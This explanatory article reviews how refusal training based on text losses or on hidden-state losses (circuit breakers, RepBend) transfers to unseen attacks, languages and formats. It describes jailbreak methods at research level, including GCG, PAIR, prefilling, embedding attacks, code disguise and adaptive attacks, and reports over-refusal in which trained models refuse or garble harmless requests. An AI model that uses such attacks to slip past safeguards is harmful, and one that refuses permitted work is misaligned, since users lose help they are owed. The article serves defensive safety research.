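# How refusal trained on hidden states or on text transfers to unseen prompts, languages and harms

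## Two ways to train refusal, and how transfer is tested

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, some of it dangerous. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that the refusal examples developers add are few compared with that text and generally in English, although the model can also read other languages and formats. Transfer is the extent to which refusal learned from those examples carries over to requests unlike them, such as requests that are disguised, involve a new kind of harm, or come in Swahili or as a picture.

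Developers can train refusal by grading the text a model produces (token-supervised refusal training) or its internal activity as it reads or writes (a hidden-state loss). Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that training on hidden states transfers further, because many differently worded requests lead through the same internal states to the same harmful answer.

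### Hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), adds another vector to it and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is a hidden state, or activation, written here as $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ for layer $\ell$, token $t$ and input $x$. Llama-3-8B, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 hidden states. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

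### Losses on text

A loss is a number that training tries to make small by adjusting the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the negative log-probability of a target response. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ a prompt, and $y$ a response of $n$ tokens. For a harmful prompt, $y$ is a refusal. If the model gives the refusal's opening token a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The training data also include ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples, and that was enough for two models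 of seven and eight billion parameters to turn down more than 90% of harmful test prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compares two responses to one prompt. In refusal training the preferred response $y^{+}$ is a refusal and the rejected response $y^{-}$ is a harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y^{+})-\rho(y^{-})]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

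Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\rho(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of response $y$ since then, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its frozen copy. Unlike SFT, DPO shows the model examples of bad answers. Neither loss directly measures the model's internal computation, so two models that assign the same probabilities to the same text get the same loss even if they compute those probabilities differently.

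### Losses on hidden states

A hidden-state loss needs a set of harmful text and a retain set, the examples on which activations should stay as they were. Most versions fit the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}(\theta)=c_s\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\big[m\big(h_\theta(x),h_0(x)\big)\big]+c_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2$$

in which $h_0$ are the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training. The function $m$ is small once activations on harmful text have moved where the designer wants them, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between moving and keeping.

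Methods differ in where they send the hidden states. Zou and colleagues considered a random vector and a refusal-like state, but chose representation rerouting, which accepts any state orthogonal to the original. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a training objective that includes a reward for distance from the original state. The general form of this training doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so the model may produce nonsense where an SFT model would apologize.

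The two families also overlap in practice. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains activations on harmful prompts to line up with chosen internal directions, and adds an ordinary SFT term on refusal text.

### The harmfulness direction

Those internal directions come from a simple calculation. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the hidden states of each at a fixed layer and token, subtract, and rescale the result to length one:

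$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\|_2},\qquad s(x)=h(x)^\top v$$

The vector $v$ is the harmfulness direction. The projection $s(x)$ measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies along $v$. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls this projection the harmfulness score.

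Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (4, 3) and a harmless mean of (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean then scores 4.8 and the harmless mean −0.2. If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds the midpoint, 2.3, four new prompts might give the following results.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | Outcome at threshold 2.3 |
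|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in English | (4, 2.5) | 4.4 | refuses |
| The same request in a low-resource language | (2, 1) | 2.0 | answers |
| Harmless request in that language | (0, −1) | −0.8 | answers |
| Harmless English question about "killing" a computer process | (3, 1) | 2.6 | refuses |

The translated request still scores well above its harmless neighbour, so the information that it is harmful is present, but it falls below a cutoff that suits English. Aziz and colleagues measured a downward shift of this kind in real models. Lowering the cutoff to 1.9 would catch the translated request, but it would also catch the harmless process question, which scores higher. No single cutoff gets all four prompts right, so training would have to move the points.

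In real models, refusal is more complicated than comparing one number with one cutoff. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made models refuse harmless instructions by adding a vector of this type to their activations, which suggested that models represent harm and refusal as the same thing. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) then found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, group by whether the model is about to refuse. Refusal itself may involve several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), steering a model along eleven of them changed the kind of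 refusal it gave.

### The case for each side

Training refusal on text may teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions without safety training on harmful answers, and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. The paper also tested a base model, Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When its replies were forced to open with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1% without any training. A loss on text can therefore fall a long way without the model learning much beyond an opening phrase, and an attack that gets past the opening meets little resistance.

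Text training can also teach a model to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm but keep the rest of the wording. Before SFT, a Llama-3 model whose refusals had been removed refused 3.63% of these harmless rewrites. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them, along with 96.39% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details. When ordinary questions carried most of the weight in the loss, the rates were 71.37% and 45.38%. Refusal did transfer beyond the training prompts, but it partly followed their phrasing and topic.

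Text losses also change a model's hidden states, because their gradients pass back through every layer. Jain and colleagues found that SFT, DPO and an unlearning method all separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into distinct clusters. In their small synthetic models, the separation was wider under DPO and unlearning than under SFT. Llama chat models showed the same clustering. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024), a case study of GPT-2, found that DPO shifted the residual stream out of regions that had produced toxic text.

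Lu and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Training on a prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the probability of $y$ for another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x',x)$, which they compute from the model's gradients. Assuming near-linearity, they show that the similarity of the two prompts' hidden states bounds $K$ from above. So even when refusal is trained on text, its transfer depends on how similar the prompts' hidden states are. Text losses can also affect more than the first few tokens of a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of the response.

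Zou and colleagues argue for hidden-state losses because they cover outputs instead of inputs. Nobody can list every way of asking for a dangerous recipe, but the recipe is much the same however the user asks, and so, they argue, is the internal process that writes it. Disrupting that process should therefore work whatever form the attack takes. The weak point is the assumption that the process stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. If that holds generally, a loss aimed at harmfulness may need to target several directions, while training that strengthens refusal may act on a direction that more categories share.

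### Three conditions for transfer

The disagreement becomes easier to test once it is broken into parts. Refusal training transfers to a new kind of input if

1. the new input evokes the representation that the training targeted,
2. the training changed what follows from that representation, and
3. harmless inputs do not evoke it.

These apply to text losses as well, with the difference that nobody chose the representation: it is whatever the gradients happened to strengthen.

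Refusal training on hidden states can fail to transfer to requests disguised as program code. Chua and colleagues found that the hidden states of such requests were close to those of benign prompts and nearly orthogonal to both the harmfulness and the refusal direction. Their loss amplifies an existing projection, and these requests had almost no projection to amplify. Jain and colleagues found the equivalent in text training, where successful attacks produced activations resembling those of safe inputs.

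A model can also fail by recognizing harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that suppress the refusal signal while the model's internal representation of harm stays strong, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness remains easier to decode than refusal across long adversarial conversations. In such cases, the model represents the harm, but training has not tied refusal to that representation closely enough. Lu and colleagues measured high similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words. SFT barely changed that similarity, so whatever raises refusal on one kind of prompt also raises it on the other.

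### Held-out tests, in order of distance

A held-out test uses a kind of input that the training data lacked. The data in most of these experiments are single requests in plain English, and the tests move away from them roughly in this order:

1. new requests of familiar kinds, still in plain English;
2. attacks, meaning the same requests reworked to defeat refusal by a method absent from training;
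3. categories of harm left out of training;
4. other languages, above all low-resource ones;
5. other formats, such as code, ciphers and tool calls, in which the model operates software;
6. conversations in which the harm emerges over several turns;
7. images, for models that accept them.

The ranking is based on surface form, which only roughly indicates distance inside the model. Chua and colleagues measured code-disguised requests in English as further from the harmful cluster than plain English requests wrapped in a fictional persona.

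"Held out" also means only that the test data was left out of the researchers' own training. Zou and colleagues, like most who followed them, started from models that had already been through a company's refusal training, so a good score on a new language or attack may partly reflect data that no outsider has seen. Two losses are easiest to compare when both start from the same model and use the same examples. Chua and colleagues trained SFT on the same data as their own method but trained DPO on a different preference set, so their comparison with SFT is better evidence about the effect of the loss.

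### Reading the scores

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, so lower is safer. Qi and colleagues compute it on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge whether each reply is harmful. Xue and colleagues instead search replies for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. The choice matters particularly for hidden-state training, because a reply of pure gibberish counts as a successful attack under the phrase search but as safe under the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published ASR comparisons are between unlike things or rest on weak measurement. ASRs from different papers should not be ranked against each other without checking the requests, the attacks and the judge.

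Even a well-measured ASR can mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible result. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests or answering them with nonsense. Lu and colleagues give the example of asking how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Both kinds of training can produce a low ASR by making a model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. After Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama-3 model on refusals and generic harmless examples, its ASR on one harmful benchmark fell from 84.55% to zero, but it also refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. Chua and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on its hidden states, using Yousefpour and colleagues' representation-bending loss. Its average ASR fell from 63.2% to 1.9%, but it refused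 every prompt in XSTest.

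## Attacks not seen in training: the circuit-breaker experiment

The claim that training on hidden states transfers further than training on text rests on an experiment by Zou and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2024. They trained two open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on their own hidden states for about 20 minutes each, then attacked both with methods absent from the training data. On average, the attack success rate fell by about 90%.

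### Representation rerouting, step by step

For representation rerouting (RR), Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests, with harmful answers, across many categories. They call this text the circuit-breaker set. The retain set combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, with the harmless prompts of XSTest, so a circuit-breaker model's score on XSTest is not a held-out result.

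Llama-3 needed two additions because it already refuses most harmful requests. A model that is refusing is not in the internal state that produces a harmful answer, so training on the plain request would alter the wrong state. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve Llama-3's existing refusals.

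Training keeps a frozen copy of the original model beside the copy it updates. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Pass harmful text $x_s$ and retain text $x_r$ through both copies, and record the hidden states at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, this covers the tokens of the request as well as those of the answer.
2. Compute the rerouting loss, $\mathcal{L}_s=\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big)$.
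3. Compute the retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_r=\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\|_2$, which is the straight-line distance between the two copies' hidden states.
4. Update the trained copy to reduce $c_s\mathcal{L}_s+c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, where $c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)$ and $c_r=\alpha\frac{t}{2T}$ at step $t$ of $T$.

The cosine in the rerouting loss is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the original hidden state on some harmful text is (3, 4). Training starts from this state, so the loss is initially 1. If training moves the state to (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25, or 0.6. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0, so the loss is also 0 and no longer changes the state.

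In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to the original. A Llama-3 hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the vectors at right angles to it fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. All of them give a loss of zero, so training on this loss doesn't push the model toward sensible ones. The cosine also doesn't depend on a vector's length, and Zou and colleagues observed that the lengths often grew dramatically once the circuit breaker took effect.

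The coefficients initially favor disrupting the harmful states, then give more and more weight to preserving the harmless ones. For Llama-3, with $T=150$ and $\alpha=10$, the rerouting weight starts near 10 and falls to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end. The retain weight starts near zero and rises to 2.5 and then 5. The schedule for Mistral was the same, but with $\alpha=5$.

The updates go into LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added alongside the model's weights. Zou and colleagues placed them in every linear layer from 0 to 20 and none in later layers. They chose adapters over direct changes to the weights because training was more stable and preserved the model's ordinary behaviour better. The 150 training steps, with 16 examples per batch, ran on a single GPU.

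### Why the attack should not matter

Zou and colleagues argued that the same internal process produces a harmful answer however the user asks for it. They also argued that a harmful answer takes many tokens to write, and an attacker has to keep control of the model through all of them. A model whose harmful states no longer lead to harmful output can fail to complete the answer at any point, even after it has begun to comply.

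They checked this on a few examples by measuring the cosine similarity between the original and the trained model's hidden states. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the similarity fell sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated a word. On Mistral, a lightly obfuscated version of one opening produced little change until the model began generating. They say that models under attack commonly start on harmful content, then turn to meaningless text before revealing any harmful information. In the Mistral example, obfuscation delayed the circuit breaker, so the defence depended on the model's own answer to trigger it.

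Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran a broader check in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They made variants of 159 harmful behaviours, using random capital letters or one of five other languages. They then measured how far circuit-breaker training had moved Llama-3's hidden states on each variant, relative to the plain version, and kept the smallest ratio for each behaviour. If surface form made no difference, these ratios would be close to 1. They averaged 0.63 by straight-line distance and 0.49 by cosine distance. The ratios measure movement inside the model, not whether it complied, but they suggest that rerouting only partly carries over to altered text.

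### Results on unseen attacks

The test requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Zou and colleagues scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier and checked its judgements by hand. The table gives the ASR in percent for each test in English. R2D2 is a model trained to withstand GCG, one of these attacks.

| Attack | Mistral, original | R2D2 | Mistral + RR | Llama-3, original | Llama-3 + RR |
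|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written prompts | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Machine-written prompts (AutoDAN) | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Machine-written prompts (TAP-T) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Machine-written prompts (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimized token strings (GCG) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
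| Prefilled start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered hidden states | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| **Average of all ten tests** | **76.7** | **31.7** | **9.8** | **38.1** | **3.8** |

The tenth test in the average used translated requests. The paper's headline figures are relative reductions in these averages:

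$$\frac{76.7-9.8}{76.7}\approx 87\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{38.1-3.8}{38.1}\approx 90\%$$

One of the ten tests involves no attack. Without that test and the translations, the average over the eight remaining English attacks falls from about 84% to 11% for Mistral and from about 44% to 4% for Llama-3. The relative reductions are the same as for all ten tests.

General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to conversational tasks out of ten, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Another Llama-3 model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling hidden states and had an average ASR of 0.8%, so it is hard to tell how much of that result came from rerouting.

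Prefilling, optimized input vectors and altered hidden states account for about two thirds of the total fall in Llama-3's average ASR, and all three attacks need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. The four attacks that consist of readable prompts are more relevant to someone worried about users typing clever prompts into a chat service. On those four, the original Llama-3's average ASR was already only 12%, and RR reduced it to 2.4%, which is still a large relative reduction.

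PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, was the most successful attack on Mistral after rerouting, at 23.3%. On Llama-3 it succeeded 7.5% of the time, the highest rate among the readable prompts. This may be because repeated rewriting changes the substance of a request as well as its wording, so that the answer no longer passes through the states that training altered, but the experiment did not test this.

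R2D2 is the closest model in the table to a rival trained on text. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes another form of adversarial training, describes R2D2's method as fine-tuning on harmful requests with GCG strings appended, using a loss that raises the probability of safe responses and lowers that of harmful ones. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way took over 100 GPU-hours. R2D2 did better than the circuit-breaker Mistral on GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training, but far worse on TAP-T and PAIR. In *MixAT*'s own tests, R2D2 similarly had an ASR of 0% on GCG but 65% on prompts reworded to be persuasive.

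That pattern supports Zou and colleagues' point that training against one attack does not necessarily protect against others, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden-state loss made the difference. *MixAT* groups R2D2 with models based on Zephyr-7B, a different chat model from Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the gap between 76.7% and 31.7% does not measure the effect of adversarial training on a single model. Scores also vary a good deal between papers. R2D2's ASR under PAIR is 59.9% in Zou and colleagues' results and 7.5% in *MixAT*'s.

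### What was held out

None of the attacks appeared in the training data. However, Zou and colleagues chose their hyperparameters (settings such as $\alpha$) using results on attack cases from HarmBench's validation set, so the design was not entirely independent of the attacks. The benefit was probably small, because there were so few settings to choose.

Prefilling, which makes the model continue an answer that already begins by complying, is closer to the training than the word "unseen" suggests. The circuit-breaker set contains many harmful answers, some without a preceding request, and the rerouting loss applies to every token of them. Training therefore covered almost exactly the states that prefilling puts a model in, so the fall from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3 partly reflects performance on familiar cases. The optimized strings and rewritten prompts are better tests of transfer.

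The harmful requests in the test were new only in their wording. Zou and colleagues kept near-copies of them out of training by removing any example whose BLEU score against a standard HarmBench request exceeded 0.3. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Explain ways to open a door without its key" share almost none, so a filter like this would allow one in training and the other in the test. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues examined categories of harm left out of training.

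The main result therefore concerns attacks not seen in training that seek kinds of harm the training did cover. That is a fair test of the argument for covering outputs instead of inputs.

### The loss or the data

"Original" in the table means the chat model as its company released it. The circuit-breaker models were trained on an extra set of harmful requests and answers. A larger gap in the comparison is that Zou and colleagues did not train a third version on the same examples with SFT or DPO. Their experiment therefore shows what RR and its data achieved together, but not how much of that came from using a loss on hidden states.

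Extra data alone could have produced part of the improvement, particularly on Mistral. The original Mistral complied with 57.8% of harmful requests without any attack, and Zou and colleagues describe it as lacking a trained refusal mechanism. Lu and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 refusals suggests that ordinary SFT would have lowered that number considerably. Llama-3 is more informative because it had already had extensive refusal training and still failed most of the time under prefilling. But even for Llama-3, the experiment doesn't show what SFT on the circuit-breaker data would have done.

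Ablations, which change one component and leave the rest alone, give some idea of how much the data mattered. Zou and colleagues measured an average ASR of 2.5% over six attacks for Llama-3 trained with the full method. Removing the training text designed to get past refusals raised the ASR to 5.8%. Removing the refusals from the retain set lowered it to 0.6% but also reduced the model's general ability. The choice of examples could therefore change the ASR severalfold with the same loss function.

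They also kept the data and changed the loss. Instead of making harmful states orthogonal to the originals, these variants pulled them towards random vectors. The outcome depended on the model:

- On Llama-3, pulling towards one fixed random vector failed to converge. This is the loss used in RMU, an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge. A new random vector at each step also failed when its entries were centred on zero. With all entries positive, training worked but left an ASR of 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. Both models scored 8.0 on MT-Bench.
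- On Mistral, the random targets gave lower ASRs than the cosine loss. The fixed vector reached 2.8% and the changing positive vector 6.1%, while the cosine loss reached 7.0%. The fixed vector also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss.

Zou and colleagues preferred the cosine loss for its stability and its balance between safety and ability, and the results support that choice. But on Mistral, training toward a random destination blocked more attacks, so the results do not show that orthogonality is special. All the losses in this ablation act on hidden states, so it does not settle how they compare with text training.

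### Later tests of the circuit-breaker models

Zou and colleagues released their trained models, and other researchers have since attacked them. The GCG result for Llama-3 has held up well, though measurements of the undefended model vary somewhat. The original paper reported an ASR of 44.5% on the undefended model and 2.5% on the circuit-breaker version. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 35% and 2% for standard GCG over 200 HarmBench requests, and Simko and colleagues measured 31.25% and 2.86% on a smaller set.

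*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports the opposite. On 100 GCG prompts, the original Llama-3 gave safe replies 84% of the time and the circuit-breaker version 65%. The paper describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined refusal direction. RR does not work that way, which raises some doubt about which model or method the paper tested. Two closer replications contradict this result, so it deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

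Attacks designed with the defence in mind have done much better than the standard ones. An improved version of GCG in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* raised the attack success rate on the circuit-breaker Llama-3 from 2% to 23%, and to 50% on a subset of requests where the original model had already failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack trained by reinforcement learning reached 100% on HarmBench. Schwinn and Geisler showed in 2024 that the original evaluation overstated the models' robustness to unconstrained attacks in embedding space.

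RR therefore transfers well to unseen attacks developed against other models, but not to every attack that a determined attacker could develop against RR itself. The original argument was that the attack is irrelevant, which implied that RR should transfer to those attacks too.

How badly the defence appears to fail under attack also depends on which classifier judges the replies. Simko and colleagues ran six versions of an embedding attack on each of 41 harmful behaviours and kept the worst result for each behaviour. With HarmBench's classifier, the ASR was 100% for the original model and 90% for the circuit-breaker model. With StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, it was 90% for the original and 29% for the circuit-breaker model. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier tended to count a reply as harmful because of its first few words, even if the rest was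 nonsense. RR often lets an answer begin and then derails it, so this classifier will understate RR's effect.

Training a new model with the circuit-breaker method is a stricter test than attacking the released models. Simko and colleagues came close to doing this in an ablation of their own defence. They removed parts of their loss until it resembled the circuit-breaker loss, then used it to train Llama-3 on different data. The resulting model performed much like the released one, so the robustness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or dataset.

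Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained both models from the released code and found a serious side effect. Retraining cut the ASR of GCG attacks optimized directly against each model from 5% to 0% for Llama-3 and from 77% to 2% for Mistral. But on 1,320 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the retrained Llama-3 gave garbled answers 77.1% of the time and the retrained Mistral 22.1%. Much of the garbled text repeated the same fragment over and over.

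The 77% figure comes from a model that Wertheizer and colleagues retrained, not the one that Zou and colleagues released. Wertheizer and colleagues applied the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20, and took their examples from a different dataset, WildGuardMix. They were also comparing circuit breakers with their own defence, so they had less reason to look for the settings that suited circuit breakers best.

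It does show that the field's checks for damage can miss a model's loss of the ability to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The retrained Llama-3 produced gibberish on most of the OR-Bench prompts but lost only 0.18 points on MT-Bench and 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Zou and colleagues relied on MT-Bench and a group of tests that includes MMLU to show that RR preserved their models' general abilities.

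## The same data under SFT, DPO and hidden-state losses: the RepBend comparison

The circuit-breaker experiment did not include a model trained on the same examples with a text loss. Yousefpour and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. Starting from the same two chat models as Zou and colleagues, they drew on one pool of data to train models with SFT, DPO, circuit breakers and their own hidden-state method, representation bending (RepBend). They also trained models with negative preference optimization (NPO), a text loss that makes harmful answers less probable. RepBend had the lowest average ASR on both models, but text losses beat circuit breakers on several tests.

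### How RepBend moves hidden states

RepBend minimizes a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2-\alpha\|v_u\|_2-\beta\,\text{cos\_sim}(A_u)+\gamma\,\text{KL}(M\,|\,M')$$

$M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the model being trained. The vector $v_s$ is the difference between their hidden states on safe text, and $v_u$ is the same difference on unsafe text.

- The retain term, $\frac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2$, keeps hidden states on safe text where they were. Safe text includes harmless conversations and also harmful requests followed by refusals.
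- The forget term, $-\alpha\|v_u\|_2$, rewards distance from the original states on harmful requests followed by harmful answers.
- The cosine term rewards the trained model for having similar hidden states across harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. The retain term holds the refusals nearly still, so the similarity can rise most easily if the other states move towards them.
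- The KL term penalizes changes in the model's next-token probabilities on safe text.

The representation rerouting loss reaches its minimum once a harmful state is at right angles to its original, but RepBend's forget term keeps falling as the state moves further away. If the original state is (3, 4) and $\alpha=0.5$, as in the paper, moving the state to (4, −3) brings the rerouting loss to zero and gives a forget term of about −3.5. Moving it further, to (8, −6), lowers the forget term to about −5.6. Only the other three loss terms and the limited number of training steps restrict how far the state moves.

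In RepBend, Yousefpour and colleagues apply the forget term from layer 20 upwards and the retain term at every layer. When they removed the cosine term, Llama-3 gave many more harmful replies. Removing the KL term made it refuse more XSTest prompts, and weighting that term too heavily raised the attack success rate on HarmBench. The KL term acts on output probabilities, so RepBend's balance between safety and helpfulness depends partly on a loss on text.

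### What the methods shared

The pool held 10,000 samples from each of three public datasets. WildGuardMix contributed plain and adversarial requests with both harmless and harmful responses. WildJailbreak contributed harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer that an uncensored model had written. UltraChat contributed ordinary conversations.

Each method used a different part of this pool. SFT trained only on the safe text, and DPO used only the WildJailbreak pairs, so it never trained on a harmless request. NPO used the unsafe text as examples to unlearn and the safe text as a retain set. This is close to the data RepBend used, so NPO is the best-matched text loss to compare with it.

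Tuning was less even, since the paper reports a grid search only for RepBend. The search covered batch size, learning rate, number of steps, the three loss weights and the choice of layers, and took 60 hours on sixteen GPUs. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend can be sensitive to these choices, so some of its lead may come from the extra tuning.

Of the eight safety benchmarks, they count only WildGuardTest as in distribution, because it comes from the same source as WildGuardMix. The other seven count as out of distribution:

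- HarmBench, here 320 harmful requests without any attack;
- DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from online communities;
- a jailbreak set from TrustLLM, a broader benchmark of trustworthiness;
- PAP, in which another model rewrites requests to be persuasive;
- GCG, prefilling and optimized input embeddings, which need more access to the model.

These tests vary widely in how closely they resemble the training data. HarmBench's plain English requests are about as similar to it as a held-out test can be. The training data also contained adversarial prompts, so DAN and TrustLLM test new examples of a fairly familiar kind. GCG and input-embedding attacks resemble the training data less.

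### SFT and DPO on plain and harmless requests

Yousefpour and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on only two of the eight safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on those two, followed by compliance with prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, where higher is better. "WildJailbreak harmless" consists of harmless requests that look adversarial. All figures except MT-Bench are percentages.

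| Model and training | HarmBench ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak harmless compliance | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, original** | 22.19 | 15.49 | 85.11 | 92.0 | 7.84 |
| SFT | 1.56 | 10.15 | 80.44 | 90.8 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 3.13 | 0.67 | 63.11 | 28.4 | 7.54 |
| NPO | 2.19 | 0.95 | 74.45 | 43.2 | 7.79 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 3.75 | 7.88 | 84.44 | 89.2 | 7.74 |
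| RepBend | 0.31 | 7.34 | 84.11 | 89.2 | 7.71 |
| **Mistral-7B, original** | 50.94 | 53.00 | 85.78 | 100.0 | 7.72 |
| SFT | 4.69 | 15.49 | 78.89 | 96.8 | 5.98 |
| DPO | 25.63 | 36.45 | 83.56 | 99.6 | 7.57 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 2.80 | 68.89 | 70.0 | 7.31 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 16.25 | 16.29 | 86.89 | 97.6 | 7.58 |
| RepBend | 1.56 | 8.95 | 84.89 | 93.6 | 7.50 |

On Llama-3, RepBend complied with one of the 320 HarmBench requests, SFT with five, DPO with ten and circuit breakers with twelve. The gap between one and five could easily be chance. Yousefpour and colleagues also matched RepBend's ASR of 0.31% without changing the weights, by putting a short safety instruction before each request. But the instruction reduced compliance with harmless requests more than RepBend did, to 65.6% on the WildJailbreak set.

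The methods differ more on Mistral. The model trained with RepBend complied with five harmful requests, compared with 15 for SFT, 52 for circuit breakers and 82 for DPO. SFT, which uses a plain loss on refusal text, did much better on new harmful requests than circuit breakers, which use a hidden-state loss, and its model answered about as many harmless ones.

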